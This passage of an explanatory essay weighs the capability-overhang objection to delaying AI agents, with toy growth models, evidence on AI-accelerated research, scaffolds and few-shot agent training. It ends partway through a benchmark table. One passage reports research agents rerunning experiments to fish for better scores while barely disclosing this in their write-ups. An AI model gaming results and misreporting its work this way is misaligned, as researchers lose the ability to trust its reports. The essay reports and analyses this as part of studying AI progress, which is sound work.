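# Capability overhang from delaying AI agents while the underlying models improve

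## AI models, agents and the idea of an overhang

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by making a plan, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and deciding what to do next based on the results. Most recent agents run on large language models, the neural networks behind ordinary chatbots, which developers train on huge amounts of text. Some people who worry about the risks of AI have proposed holding agents back while work on the models continues. Critics warn of a capability overhang, in which abilities build up unused in the models and then emerge in one large jump when somebody turns the models into agents. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how fast the overhang grows and how quickly anyone could put the unused abilities to use, and partly about what people would do with the extra time.

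### One task, done two ways

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice, and a programmer wants to find the fault. The programmer describes the problem to a chat model and pastes in the code that handles payments. The model replies that the code never checks whether an order has already gone through, and proposes a few new lines. The programmer still has to put the lines in the right file, run the shop's automatic tests, notice that one of them now fails, and go back to the model with the error message.

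An agent starts from the same complaint, with access to the shop's files. It searches them for the payment routine, writes a small test that reproduces the double charge, changes the code and runs all the tests. When one fails, the agent reads the error message, finds that refunds relied on the old behaviour, and corrects that too. It then submits the change with a note on the cause, and the programmer may have spent two minutes on the whole task.

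A chatbot and an agent can use the same underlying model, meaning the trained network itself, and in both the model only produces text. The difference is in the software around it. In an agent, this software, called the scaffold, picks out the commands in the model's text, carries them out and feeds the results back as new input, repeating until the task is finished. A given model may not do well in this loop, because it has to stay on task over many steps and recover from its own mistakes. Developers therefore often add post-training, which covers all training after the first large run on text. One kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

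Agency is the ability to plan and carry out many steps in this way. Autonomy is how far people let a system act without approving or directing each step. The shop's agent may be able to do the whole repair but still have to ask before every command, which is high agency with low autonomy. A careless company could also combine low agency with high autonomy by letting a clumsy agent work unsupervised on its live payment system.

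### What a delay would hold back, and why

"Delaying agents" can mean stopping their development, so that nobody writes better scaffolds or trains models for long tasks. It can also mean developing agents in the laboratory but not selling them, or selling them to anyone but banning unsupervised use.

Stopping the development of agents produces an agency overhang in the strict sense, which is a gap between what an existing model could soon do if somebody developed it as an agent and what systems built on it do now. Banning only the release of agents lets developers close that gap in private, and the public sees the result all at once when the ban ends. If agents are sold but kept under supervision, outsiders can see what they can do, and the gap is between the autonomy they could handle and the autonomy people give them. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls this "deployment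 overhang". The argument about a sudden jump applies most strongly to a stop to development, because then nobody inside or outside a company has measured the gap. Agents are already commercial products, so a delay that began today would freeze them at their present level but could not prevent their arrival.

One argument for delaying agents is that a chat model's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent can act without that check. *The Agency Overhang*, a forum post from April 2023, warns that systems with strong general abilities would be much more able to gather money and computing power, manipulate large groups of people and improve themselves once they could also plan and execute well. It gives the example of AutoGPT, an early scaffold that let GPT-4 write prompts for itself in a loop. Within a day of AutoGPT's release, somebody had told it to cause as much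 destruction and suffering as possible. Restricting only agents also seems to give up little, because chat models already do a great deal of useful work. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, a post from 2024, sets out this reasoning before arguing against it. A delay would also give researchers time to learn how to control agents before anyone depends on them.

### From spare computers to hidden abilities

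The term "overhang" came into this debate from arguments about computer hardware. It appears in a long exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Dai and Crowley date to late 2008 in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky argued that computers had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to make them think, so getting the theory right could produce a sudden jump in capability. The research group AI Impacts later defined the term in *Hardware overhang* as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time somebody develops the software for one. Many more systems would then follow the first almost immediately. If the software comes earlier, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a time.

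In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) reported an argument from a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will run on about the largest computer its builders can afford, leaving little for further copies, and growth will have to wait for better machines. If the missing piece is an insight about software, hardware keeps improving until the insight arrives, and by then it can run many copies or a much faster one. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a fixed sum buys doubles every two years, and that the insight comes ten years after a single copy became affordable. The same sum would then run 2⁵, or 32, copies on the first day. Sandberg concluded that a late breakthrough would be sharp, and he thought sharpness dangerous in itself because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time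 to make the systems docile, and whoever was ahead would be tempted to compromise on safety.

Later writers kept the structure of this argument, in which one ingredient accumulates while another is missing, but changed the ingredients. The forum wiki entry *Computing Overhang* emphasizes algorithms. It cites a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. The gain took fifteen years, so the example shows how much software can add but gives little evidence about how suddenly it can do so.

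Jones (2020) argues in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that a lack of belief was keeping large technology companies from building much larger language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. They could afford a model a hundred times larger once their executives took the idea seriously, which Jones thought could happen within months.

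By 2023 people disagreed about what the term meant. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, asked friends to define "hardware overhang" and got several different answers. He advised people to avoid the term or define it each time, and suggested measuring overhang by how far the largest training runs could quickly grow. People also used the idea to argue against pausing AI. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrated the worry with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, during which hardware keeps improving and after which developers can use all of it. He looked for other technologies that had followed this pattern and found none. The argument about agents has the same form, so his finding is a reason for caution there too, although software that anyone can copy may well behave differently from past technologies.

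Meanwhile the word had moved from the machines to the models. A trained model can have abilities that nobody has yet found, and by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023 people were calling these a "capability overhang". Bringing them out is called elicitation, and the best-known case needed one sentence. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports what happened when researchers added "Let's think step by step" before GPT-3's answers to mathematical word problems:

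| Test | Correct without the sentence | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |

Nobody had retrained the model or given it a larger computer. Andy Matuschak points out in his working note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the first paper on this kind of prompting came 19 months after the paper on GPT-3. During that time, a publicly released model had been much more capable than people thought, and he takes this as a sign that reliable testing before release may be impossible. However, the result concerns short problems with a single answer, and even with the extra sentence the model got most of the GSM8K problems wrong. It shows that large abilities can go unnoticed, but not whether the ability to work through a task of several hours can go unnoticed in the same way.

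*The Agency Overhang* describes models that beat people at many tasks a human can do quickly but do badly at tasks that need long plans, such as running a software company or a cancer research programme. According to the post, these models have "lots of latent planning ability" that a scaffold can draw out by splitting the work into parts, such as writing to a memory and judging whether the last action worked. Further training might also close the gap, either abruptly or over weeks or months. The route matters little to the argument, because the danger is a fast transition. A safety test of a model without a scaffold can mislead, because the same model may be dangerous inside a good one. The post calls the speed of the transition hard to estimate and leaves open how far scaffolds could take GPT-4.

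OpenAI has since given "capability overhang" another meaning. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026), published in January, uses the term for the gap between what AI tools can do and what ordinary customers do with them. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, measured by the text the model generates while working out its answers. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) describes the gap as one between those who take advantage of the tools and everyone else. An overhang in this sense is a lost economic benefit, and the remedy is wider and deeper use. In OpenAI's report, even "agency" means the users' ability and incentive to put AI to work. The figures measure only how much reasoning people use, which may be low because their questions are simple. OpenAI calls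 the measure an imperfect proxy that does not capture the ceiling of what the tools can do.

### The argument in four premises

The objection to delaying agents comes down to four claims:

1. While the delay lasts, the underlying models keep improving.
2. Once somebody sets out to add agency to a strong model, the work goes quickly.
3. Somebody will set out to do it.
4. A sudden rise in what AI systems can do is more dangerous than the same rise spread out over time.

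The overhang argument depends on all of its assumptions. If adding agency to a strong model took a decade of research, agents' capabilities would rise gradually, however strong the models were when the research began. If every capable developer kept to the delay permanently, the models' unused ability would stay unused.

The fourth claim has respectable support, but most of it is judgement. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations among possible safety standards for the most advanced models, and add that such practices are still at an early stage. They also warn that new techniques can change a model's risk after its release, which is a milder form of the second claim. The words "the same rise" leave out a difference in timing. A delay makes the rise steeper but also later, and it avoids the harms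 that agents would have done in the meantime. Somebody could accept all four claims and still think that avoiding those harms justifies a steeper rise.

Supporters of gradual deployment argue that developers should release agents early and often, each slightly more capable or autonomous than the last, so that the gap between what the models can do and what released agents can do never becomes large. Failures would then happen while agents are still weak, which would warn developers and governments and give everyone else time to adapt.

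*The Agency Overhang* accepts that a fast transition would be dangerous, but concludes that developers should stop training stronger models. "Rushing to build agents would just make us less safe," it says. If the models stop improving, the gap stops growing and nobody has to hurry to close it. The post also asks AI companies to stop outsiders from training the companies' models to act as agents, and to hold off on their own experiments until they can run them carefully. Research would begin with GPT-3 and move on slowly to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only if people came to understand how goals form in such a system. The companies kept training stronger models, and by January 2026 OpenAI was citing results from GPT-5.2.

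## How the gap grows while agents are held back

The four premises don't establish how large the agency overhang becomes during a delay, or whether it keeps growing for as long as the delay lasts. Simple arithmetic helps with both questions. The numbers are hypothetical and chosen to keep the sums easy.

### A three-year delay in numbers

Take the length of task that an agent can manage, counted as the time a human expert would need for it, and suppose that it equals

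1 minute × 2ᵐ⁺ᵃ

where m is the contribution of the underlying model and a is the contribution of agent methods, such as better scaffolds and training on long tasks. Raising either by 1 doubles the length. Both start at 0, and without a delay both rise by 1 a year. During a delay m keeps rising and a stays at 0.

| Years since the start | Task length without a delay | Task length with a delay | Ratio |
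|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 |
| 3 | 64 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 |

Suppose the delay ends after three years. If developers can then add three years' worth of agent methods at once, *a* goes from 0 to 3 and the task length from 8 minutes to 64. This eightfold increase is the largest possible here, because it requires every method to be ready to use on the first day.

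Real agents have improved faster than the ones in the table. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this has recently grown tenfold a year, compared with fourfold in the table, although one commenter thinks measurement noise has inflated the latest estimates. If models and agent methods contributed equally to tenfold annual growth, a three-year delay would hold back a roughly 32-fold increase in time horizon.

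### Where the jump ends

The jump ends at 64 minutes, where agents would have been after three years without a delay. It goes no further because the delay has made neither the models nor the methods better than they would have been. If both then keep rising by 1 a year, the histories with and without the delay are identical from that day on.

The final rise in agents' abilities is much faster after a delay, though. Without a delay, agents take eighteen months to go from 8-minute tasks to 64-minute tasks. If adding agency takes three months, the same rise happens six times as fast. A company that had used agents all along would also have worked with 16-minute and 32-minute agents before the 64-minute ones arrived, and would know something about how they fail. After a delay, nobody has given an agent a task longer than 8 minutes.

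A delay could make agents more capable than they would have been without it if it made the models improve faster. Suppose AI companies moved their agent engineers and computers to work on models, and m reached 4 instead of 3 in three years. The systems would then manage 16 minutes before the jump and 128 minutes after it, twice the level without a delay. Anyone who expects a delay to lead to more capable agents, and not only to a more sudden jump, has to assume something like this.

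### Whether better models gain more from agency

The ratio in the table doubles every year because, in the formula, another year's worth of agent methods becomes available each year, even while nobody is allowed to use them. The improving models don't affect the ratio, which is 2ᵃ whatever the value of m.

If the stock of methods stays at a = 3, it raises the task length for a model with m = 3 from 8 minutes to 64, a gain of 56 minutes. For a model with m = 6, it raises the task length from 64 minutes to 512, a gain of 448 minutes. Both are eightfold increases. So if nobody invented new agent methods during the delay, and the old ones worked equally well on every model, a longer delay would increase the gain in minutes but not the ratio.

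The ratio is a better guide to how far people's experience has fallen behind, but the number of minutes can still matter. If a harmful project needs an agent that can work for four hours, an eightfold increase from 64 minutes to 512 passes that threshold, while the same increase from 8 minutes only reaches 64.

The ratio grows with m only if better models gain more from the same methods. The simplest case sets a equal to m:

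| m | Without agency | With agency | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 minutes | 64 minutes | 8 times |
| 6 | 64 minutes | 4,096 minutes | 64 times |

After three years the result is the same as before, with task length rising from 8 minutes to 64. After six years the jump is 64-fold instead of eightfold, and the resulting agent can do tasks of about 68 hours. In this case, each year of model progress widens the gap even if nobody invents a new agent method.

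One reason to expect the gap to grow is that errors accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it almost never finishes a task of a hundred steps. At 99% per step, it finishes about 37% of the time. A scaffold that allows a hundred steps is therefore nearly useless to the weaker model but quite useful to the stronger one.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, allow a loose comparison. The research group Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fitted those three best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A fixed value of a would produce the jump. The faster trend could mean either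 that better models gain more from the method or that developers kept improving it. Several other accelerating curves also fit the individual measures well, and reasoning is not the same as agency, so a = m remains a reasonable guess.

### Smaller jumps

Developers may not get three years' worth of agent methods immediately. Some methods are small programs that anyone can write, but others require long trial and error with working agents, which the delay has prevented. If only a third of the methods are available at once, a rises to 1 and the task length goes from 8 minutes to 16. The other factor of four then arrives only as fast as people can develop the remaining methods, so the delay has significantly postponed strong agents.

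A delay might also slow the models. If it halves their progress, m reaches 1.5 after three years, and systems manage just under 3 minutes before the jump and about 23 minutes after it.

| Case | Before the jump | After the jump | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods available at once | 8 minutes | 64 minutes | 8 times |
| A third of the methods available at once | 8 minutes | 16 minutes | 2 times |
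| Model progress halves | 2.8 minutes | 23 minutes | 8 times |
| Model progress halves, and a = m | 2.8 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.8 times |

If only model progress slows, the jump is still eightfold but starts from a lower level. If better models also gain more from agency, slower progress makes the jump smaller. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether models would keep improving at the old pace without agents, and there are three reasons to doubt that they would.

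### Lost revenue

Frontier models are expensive to train, but the companies that build them increasingly have customers to pay for it. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's application to sell shares to the public. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which revenue pays for more computing power, which leads to more revenue. He estimates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

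A ban on selling agents would remove some unknown part of this revenue. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026), another article on the filing, reports that users on the company's enterprise plan who do not write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average, while 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. Agents are best established in coding, so the users a ban would affect are probably among the more valuable ones. This is an inference from averages, however, and a customer may spend a lot just because it has many employees.

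Losing revenue from agents would take time to slow model development. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has raised $131 billion that it has not yet spent, which would pay for a lot of training during a short delay. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs its sales to keep growing, and a ban of several years on its agents would make that hard. Investors would expect this and might withdraw earlier.

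### Lost training data

When an agent repairs a program, it leaves a record of every command, every error message and the test that finally passed, which developers can use to train later models. Most of this material is useful for training a model to act over many steps, so losing it to a delay would mainly hold back agent methods, as in the case where only a third of them are ready when the delay ends. Some of it would have improved the model more generally, for example by supplying working, tested code.

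Models can also learn from their own attempts without agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which the AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. A chat model that answers mathematics problems makes plenty of mistakes to learn from. AI companies publish little about what they train on, so it is hard to judge from outside how much learning is lost while agents are held back.

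### Lost help with AI research

Agents now do much of the work of building new models. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports from Anthropic's filing that Claude writes 90% of its own code. Writing code is only part of research, and in September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a broader measure of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task here means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

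To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to evaluate that product, and small changes in where a rater draws the line between collaborating and leading could change the 26% figure substantially. But the rise since February is steep enough that it probably reflects a real change.

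METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how this help affects the pace of model progress. Their main estimate, published in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

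These figures suggest, as a rough check, that assuming the delay halves model progress is somewhat pessimistic but not far outside the evidence. If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI's help would lower the rate from 2 to 1.2, a cut of 40%. In the three-year calculation, m would then reach 1.8, and agents would manage about 28 minutes after the jump instead of 64. If progress runs at 1.4 times the old rate, the lower estimate, the cut is 23% and agents would manage about 40 minutes.

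Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI's share is smaller. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, but researchers also need computers for experiments. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computers to test those ideas. Once he counts this, AI's share falls below half. At exactly half, removing AI would cut progress by a quarter, and the agents in the example would reach about 38 minutes. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

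(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵

Cutting labour to a quarter while leaving the computers in place would therefore cut software progress to a little under half.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the overall speed-up to what it implies about researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of capability, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra to a very uncertain figure of about ten times today. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve.

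Cotra's larger concern is that the acceleration may compound, with better models speeding up the research that produces the next ones. A delay would then lose more than a fixed share of progress. Suppose, again only for illustration, that m rose by 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third with agents' help, but by only 1 each year without it. Agents would reach 1,024 minutes, about 17 hours, if there were no delay, but only 64 minutes if there were one, even after the jump. On these assumptions, holding agents back would slow AI as a whole, and most of the ability that critics expect to pile up would never have been developed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, each new idea takes more labour to find than the last, which works against acceleration.

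Agents are still poor at doing research alone. In an Epoch AI test that Owen and Bye describe, two agents, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Anthropic's Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, without internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a technique that humans had published too recently for either model to have seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

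Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mentioned this barely or not at all. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers using such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up some of the time the agents saved. One technique is a small sample, but the result fits METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most tests on which agents do well have answers that are easy to check. At present, agents seem to help mainly by doing faster what people have already decided to do.

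Delaying agents would slow the models' improvement only to a limited extent, because researchers could still get help from AI. METR's 80% figure is for AI in general, not only agents, and a chat model can still write code that a researcher pastes in and runs, though this takes more effort. Researchers could also keep using today's agents unless somebody withdrew them. If a delay banned only sales, companies would lose revenue but could still use agents for research. In most of these cases, models would keep improving, as they did before agents were of much use, but more slowly.

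### Weak agents with strong tools

The calculation treats agency as something that developers add to a strong model. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* describes another way a first agent could be powerful. People who worried about AI used to imagine systems that pursued goals from the start, badly at first, and became cleverer over the years. For a while, such an agent would have had about as much influence as an ordinary person who was not very good at planning. Language models instead became good at planning and forecasting before they had goals of their own.

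A weak new agent could ask a language model for a plan instead of making its own, carry out the first step, report what happened and ask again. It would start out nearly as good at getting things done as the best tool it could use. The better these tools become during a delay, the less time new agents would spend being weak. This is one way the gain from agency can grow as the underlying models improve.

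The post's author later added that better planning tools can help agents more than people. A tool that improves from below human level to human level at planning gives people little, since they could already plan that well, but it gives an agent an ability it lacked. Progress beyond human level helps both. Safety research that makes chat models more reliable could therefore backfire by making them better tools for later agents, unless it also helps to control those agents. The author suggested speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools.

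Commenters were not persuaded. One argued that we are very lucky to have powerful models without agency, and that hurrying to build agents would waste that luck. The same commenter argued that people can refrain from building something, citing cloning, which geneticists would presumably enjoy working on but mostly don't. Another objected that people who make dangerous AI easier to build can't expect everyone else to stop when they do.

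An agent may also have a good plan and be unable to carry it out. Epoch AI's researchers repeated their test with the answer available, giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper and also trying two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, that had apparently memorized it. None of the three matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas remains a bottleneck alongside having them. A paper is less help than an adviser who answers questions at every step, so the planning argument still holds, but better advice does little for an agent that can't follow good advice. Most current agents also use one model for both planning and acting, so the two abilities are less separate than the post assumed.

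### Pauses in other technologies

Fast catch-up after a pause is uncommon in other technologies. Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case in which an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. That case was the land speed record, which did not change from 1939 to 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963, while the war and its aftermath kept jet engines in military aircraft. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers after 1958, but several more years passed before a jet-powered car broke the record. Records then rose very fast for two years, not quite back to the old trend, and stalled again. Heninger suggests that catch-up is rare because bans seldom end completely, money and talented people leave a banned field, and the missing technology improves more slowly when it loses one of its main buyers. A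 reader commented on the AI Impacts blog that AI may differ because its bottleneck is computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. For agents, the missing technology is a better underlying model. Chat products would keep paying for better models, much as air travel paid for better jets, though they would provide less money if agents had become a large part of the business. Heninger notes that little money was at stake in racing, whereas a company that could turn a strong model into an agent would have strong reason to hurry.

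## Adding agency with software and a few training examples

How much a company gains by hurrying depends on how much of an agent it can build quickly. The scaffold is the quickest part to build because it is ordinary software and leaves the model unchanged. Training a model on a few examples takes longer but costs little compared with training a new one.

### How a scaffold works

As in the example of the online shop, a scaffold carries out the model's commands and returns the results to it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The scaffold first combines standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's task into a prompt. When the model asks for a tool, the scaffold usually runs it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage from mistakes. It then adds the request and the result to the record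 of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model.

The scaffold has to resend the record at each step because the model keeps no memory between replies. This makes long tasks expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), the model reads a total of 55,000 tokens over ten steps and about 5 million over a hundred. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold must shorten or drop older material and may drop something the model still needs.

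Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. Among the coding scaffolds in *Pairing Matters* (2026), mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and lets it decide everything else. Agentless takes the model through fixed stages, finding the faulty code and then writing a single repair, and never lets it issue commands. METR uses a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, which calls the model several times for each action, with one copy giving advice, others proposing actions, and others rating the proposals. Anthropic's Claude Code runs a simple loop, but it prompts the model to keep a to-do list and lets it start other copies of itself to search the code or plan.

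### AutoGPT and the limits of GPT-4

AutoGPT put a loop of this kind around GPT-4 within weeks of the model's release in 2023. The wrapper was easy to build, but GPT-4 could not keep going on long tasks and often failed at short ones. METR (2024) tested AutoGPT on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as setting up a small web server, fixing a fault on a computer system or looking up an answer online. It did noticeably worse than METR's own basic agent, which had only two tools and ran on the same model.

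METR also compared the effects of training and scaffolding. In the basic scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time before OpenAI's post-training and 30% of the time in the version OpenAI released in June 2023. METR's best scaffold, which reflected about a year of improvements, raised this to 38%. At every step, GPT-4 suggested eight actions, and a second model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings chose between them. The gain from 30% to 38% was small enough to be due to chance. Letting the agents run longer would probably not have helped, because scores had levelled off by the time they reached their limit of 500,000 tokens.

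The 5% is probably too low, since METR's staff spent only a day or two getting the raw model to behave like an agent. Even so, post-training seems to have mattered much more than the scaffold. Much of that post-training would continue during a delay on agents, because a chat product also needs a model that follows instructions. So a chat model from the end of a long delay would probably do something useful in a simple loop on the first day. METR's tasks were too easy to show how well it would handle a full day's work.

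### Gains measured in computing power

A gain of 8 percentage points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 20 on another. In 2023 researchers proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* defines it as the factor by which developers would need to increase the computing power used in a model's first large training run to get the same improvement. If a new prompting method raises a score as much as a fivefold increase in that computing power would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

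The survey covered five kinds of technique: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing between several candidate solutions, and producing better training data. The gains were typically between 5 and 30 times. Adapting the model always cost less than 10% of the original training run, and often less than 0.1%. Most techniques did not increase the cost of running the model afterwards, but a few raised it by up to about 100 times.

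If the computing power behind the largest models grows fourfold a year, a gain of 5 to 30 times would equal fourteen months to two and a half years of growth. That would be a large amount to release at once, but the range applies only to tests for which a technique is relevant. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but not with translation. Multiplying the gains together could also overstate their combined effect, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes. Developers now build several of these techniques into their models from the start, so adding them would release less today than in 2023. It would release more after a delay in which developers had deliberately left out tool use.

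### Seventy-eight examples

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can learn agency from a few well-chosen demonstrations. The researchers collected 78 tasks from software development and research. Four doctoral students worked on the tasks with GPT-5 as the agent, retrying until each task succeeded. The researchers then trained GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, on the recordings, which averaged 42,400 tokens. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised the score only to 47.8%.

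GLM-4.5 was already an agent when it was trained on the 78 examples. Its developers had designed it for reasoning, coding and agent work, and Xiao and colleagues mention its 90.6% success rate at calling tools. The result therefore doesn't show that 78 examples could turn a chat model into an agent, which would let almost any company build one as soon as a delay ended. The demonstrations also came from GPT-5, another capable agent, and if all developers had held agents back, there would be no such agent to copy. People could write demonstrations by hand, but that would take longer.

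AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and some of the same researchers created it. The training examples were also close to the test. Both cover software development and research, and the researchers recorded the demonstrations in the same command-line scaffold that the model later used. To illustrate their queries, Xiao and colleagues give the task of building the board game Gomoku in stages, and one of the ten test tasks is also to build a Gomoku game. On tests from other groups, the same training helped much less:

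| Test | GLM-4.5 | After the 78 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | 45.1% | 73.5% |
| Airline customer service | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| Retail customer service | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| Data science (DS-1000) | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 79.6% | 82.3% |
| Scientific computing, whole problems | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Scientific computing, parts of problems | 25.3% | 25.3% |

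The average over the seven other scores rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. Without the command-line tools, the model's average on these tests rose from 48.7% to 50.0%. Most of the 28-point gain on AgencyBench therefore probably came from learning to handle one type of task in one scaffold. That would still be valuable to somebody who wants an agent for a particular job, and it requires only a few training examples.

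### Cost and peak ability

Research on scaffolds seems to give contradictory results, partly because some studies emphasize what an agent can do and others what it costs to run. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper by Vats and Golev for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, measured both by running two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

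Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found even larger cost differences in 2026. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public index of accuracy and price results from running the same models in more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so they equate such a switch with roughly two years of progress. Across the 18 models in their data, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the choice of model did.

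Gundlach and colleagues usually compare against HAL's general scaffold, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even searching the web. They stress that a different baseline would have given different numbers. The hundredfold difference is also an extreme case, and switching scaffolds made some models more expensive or less accurate.

Cheaper agents matter for a delay even if they can't do harder tasks. If a better scaffold cuts the cost of an agent to a hundredth, the same budget pays for a hundred times as many agents. This resembles the original argument about hardware, in which software based on a late insight could immediately run on many machines. However, a company could do much of this cost-cutting within weeks of a delay ending, or later, while its agents were already in use, so the rise in the number of agents might take longer than the rise in their ability.

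### Weak and strong starting points

Scaffolds can also make a large difference to scores. Donahue (2026), in *Harness Effect*, compiled 64 cases in which somebody had run one model on one test in two scaffolds, and found a median difference of 15.6 percentage points. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, looked more closely at what lies behind such differences. Their agents had to get the code from 39 published studies running again and report a result from it. The researchers ran three models in an open scaffold called CORE-Agent, in another called OpenCode, and in the scaffold from the model's own developer:

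| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
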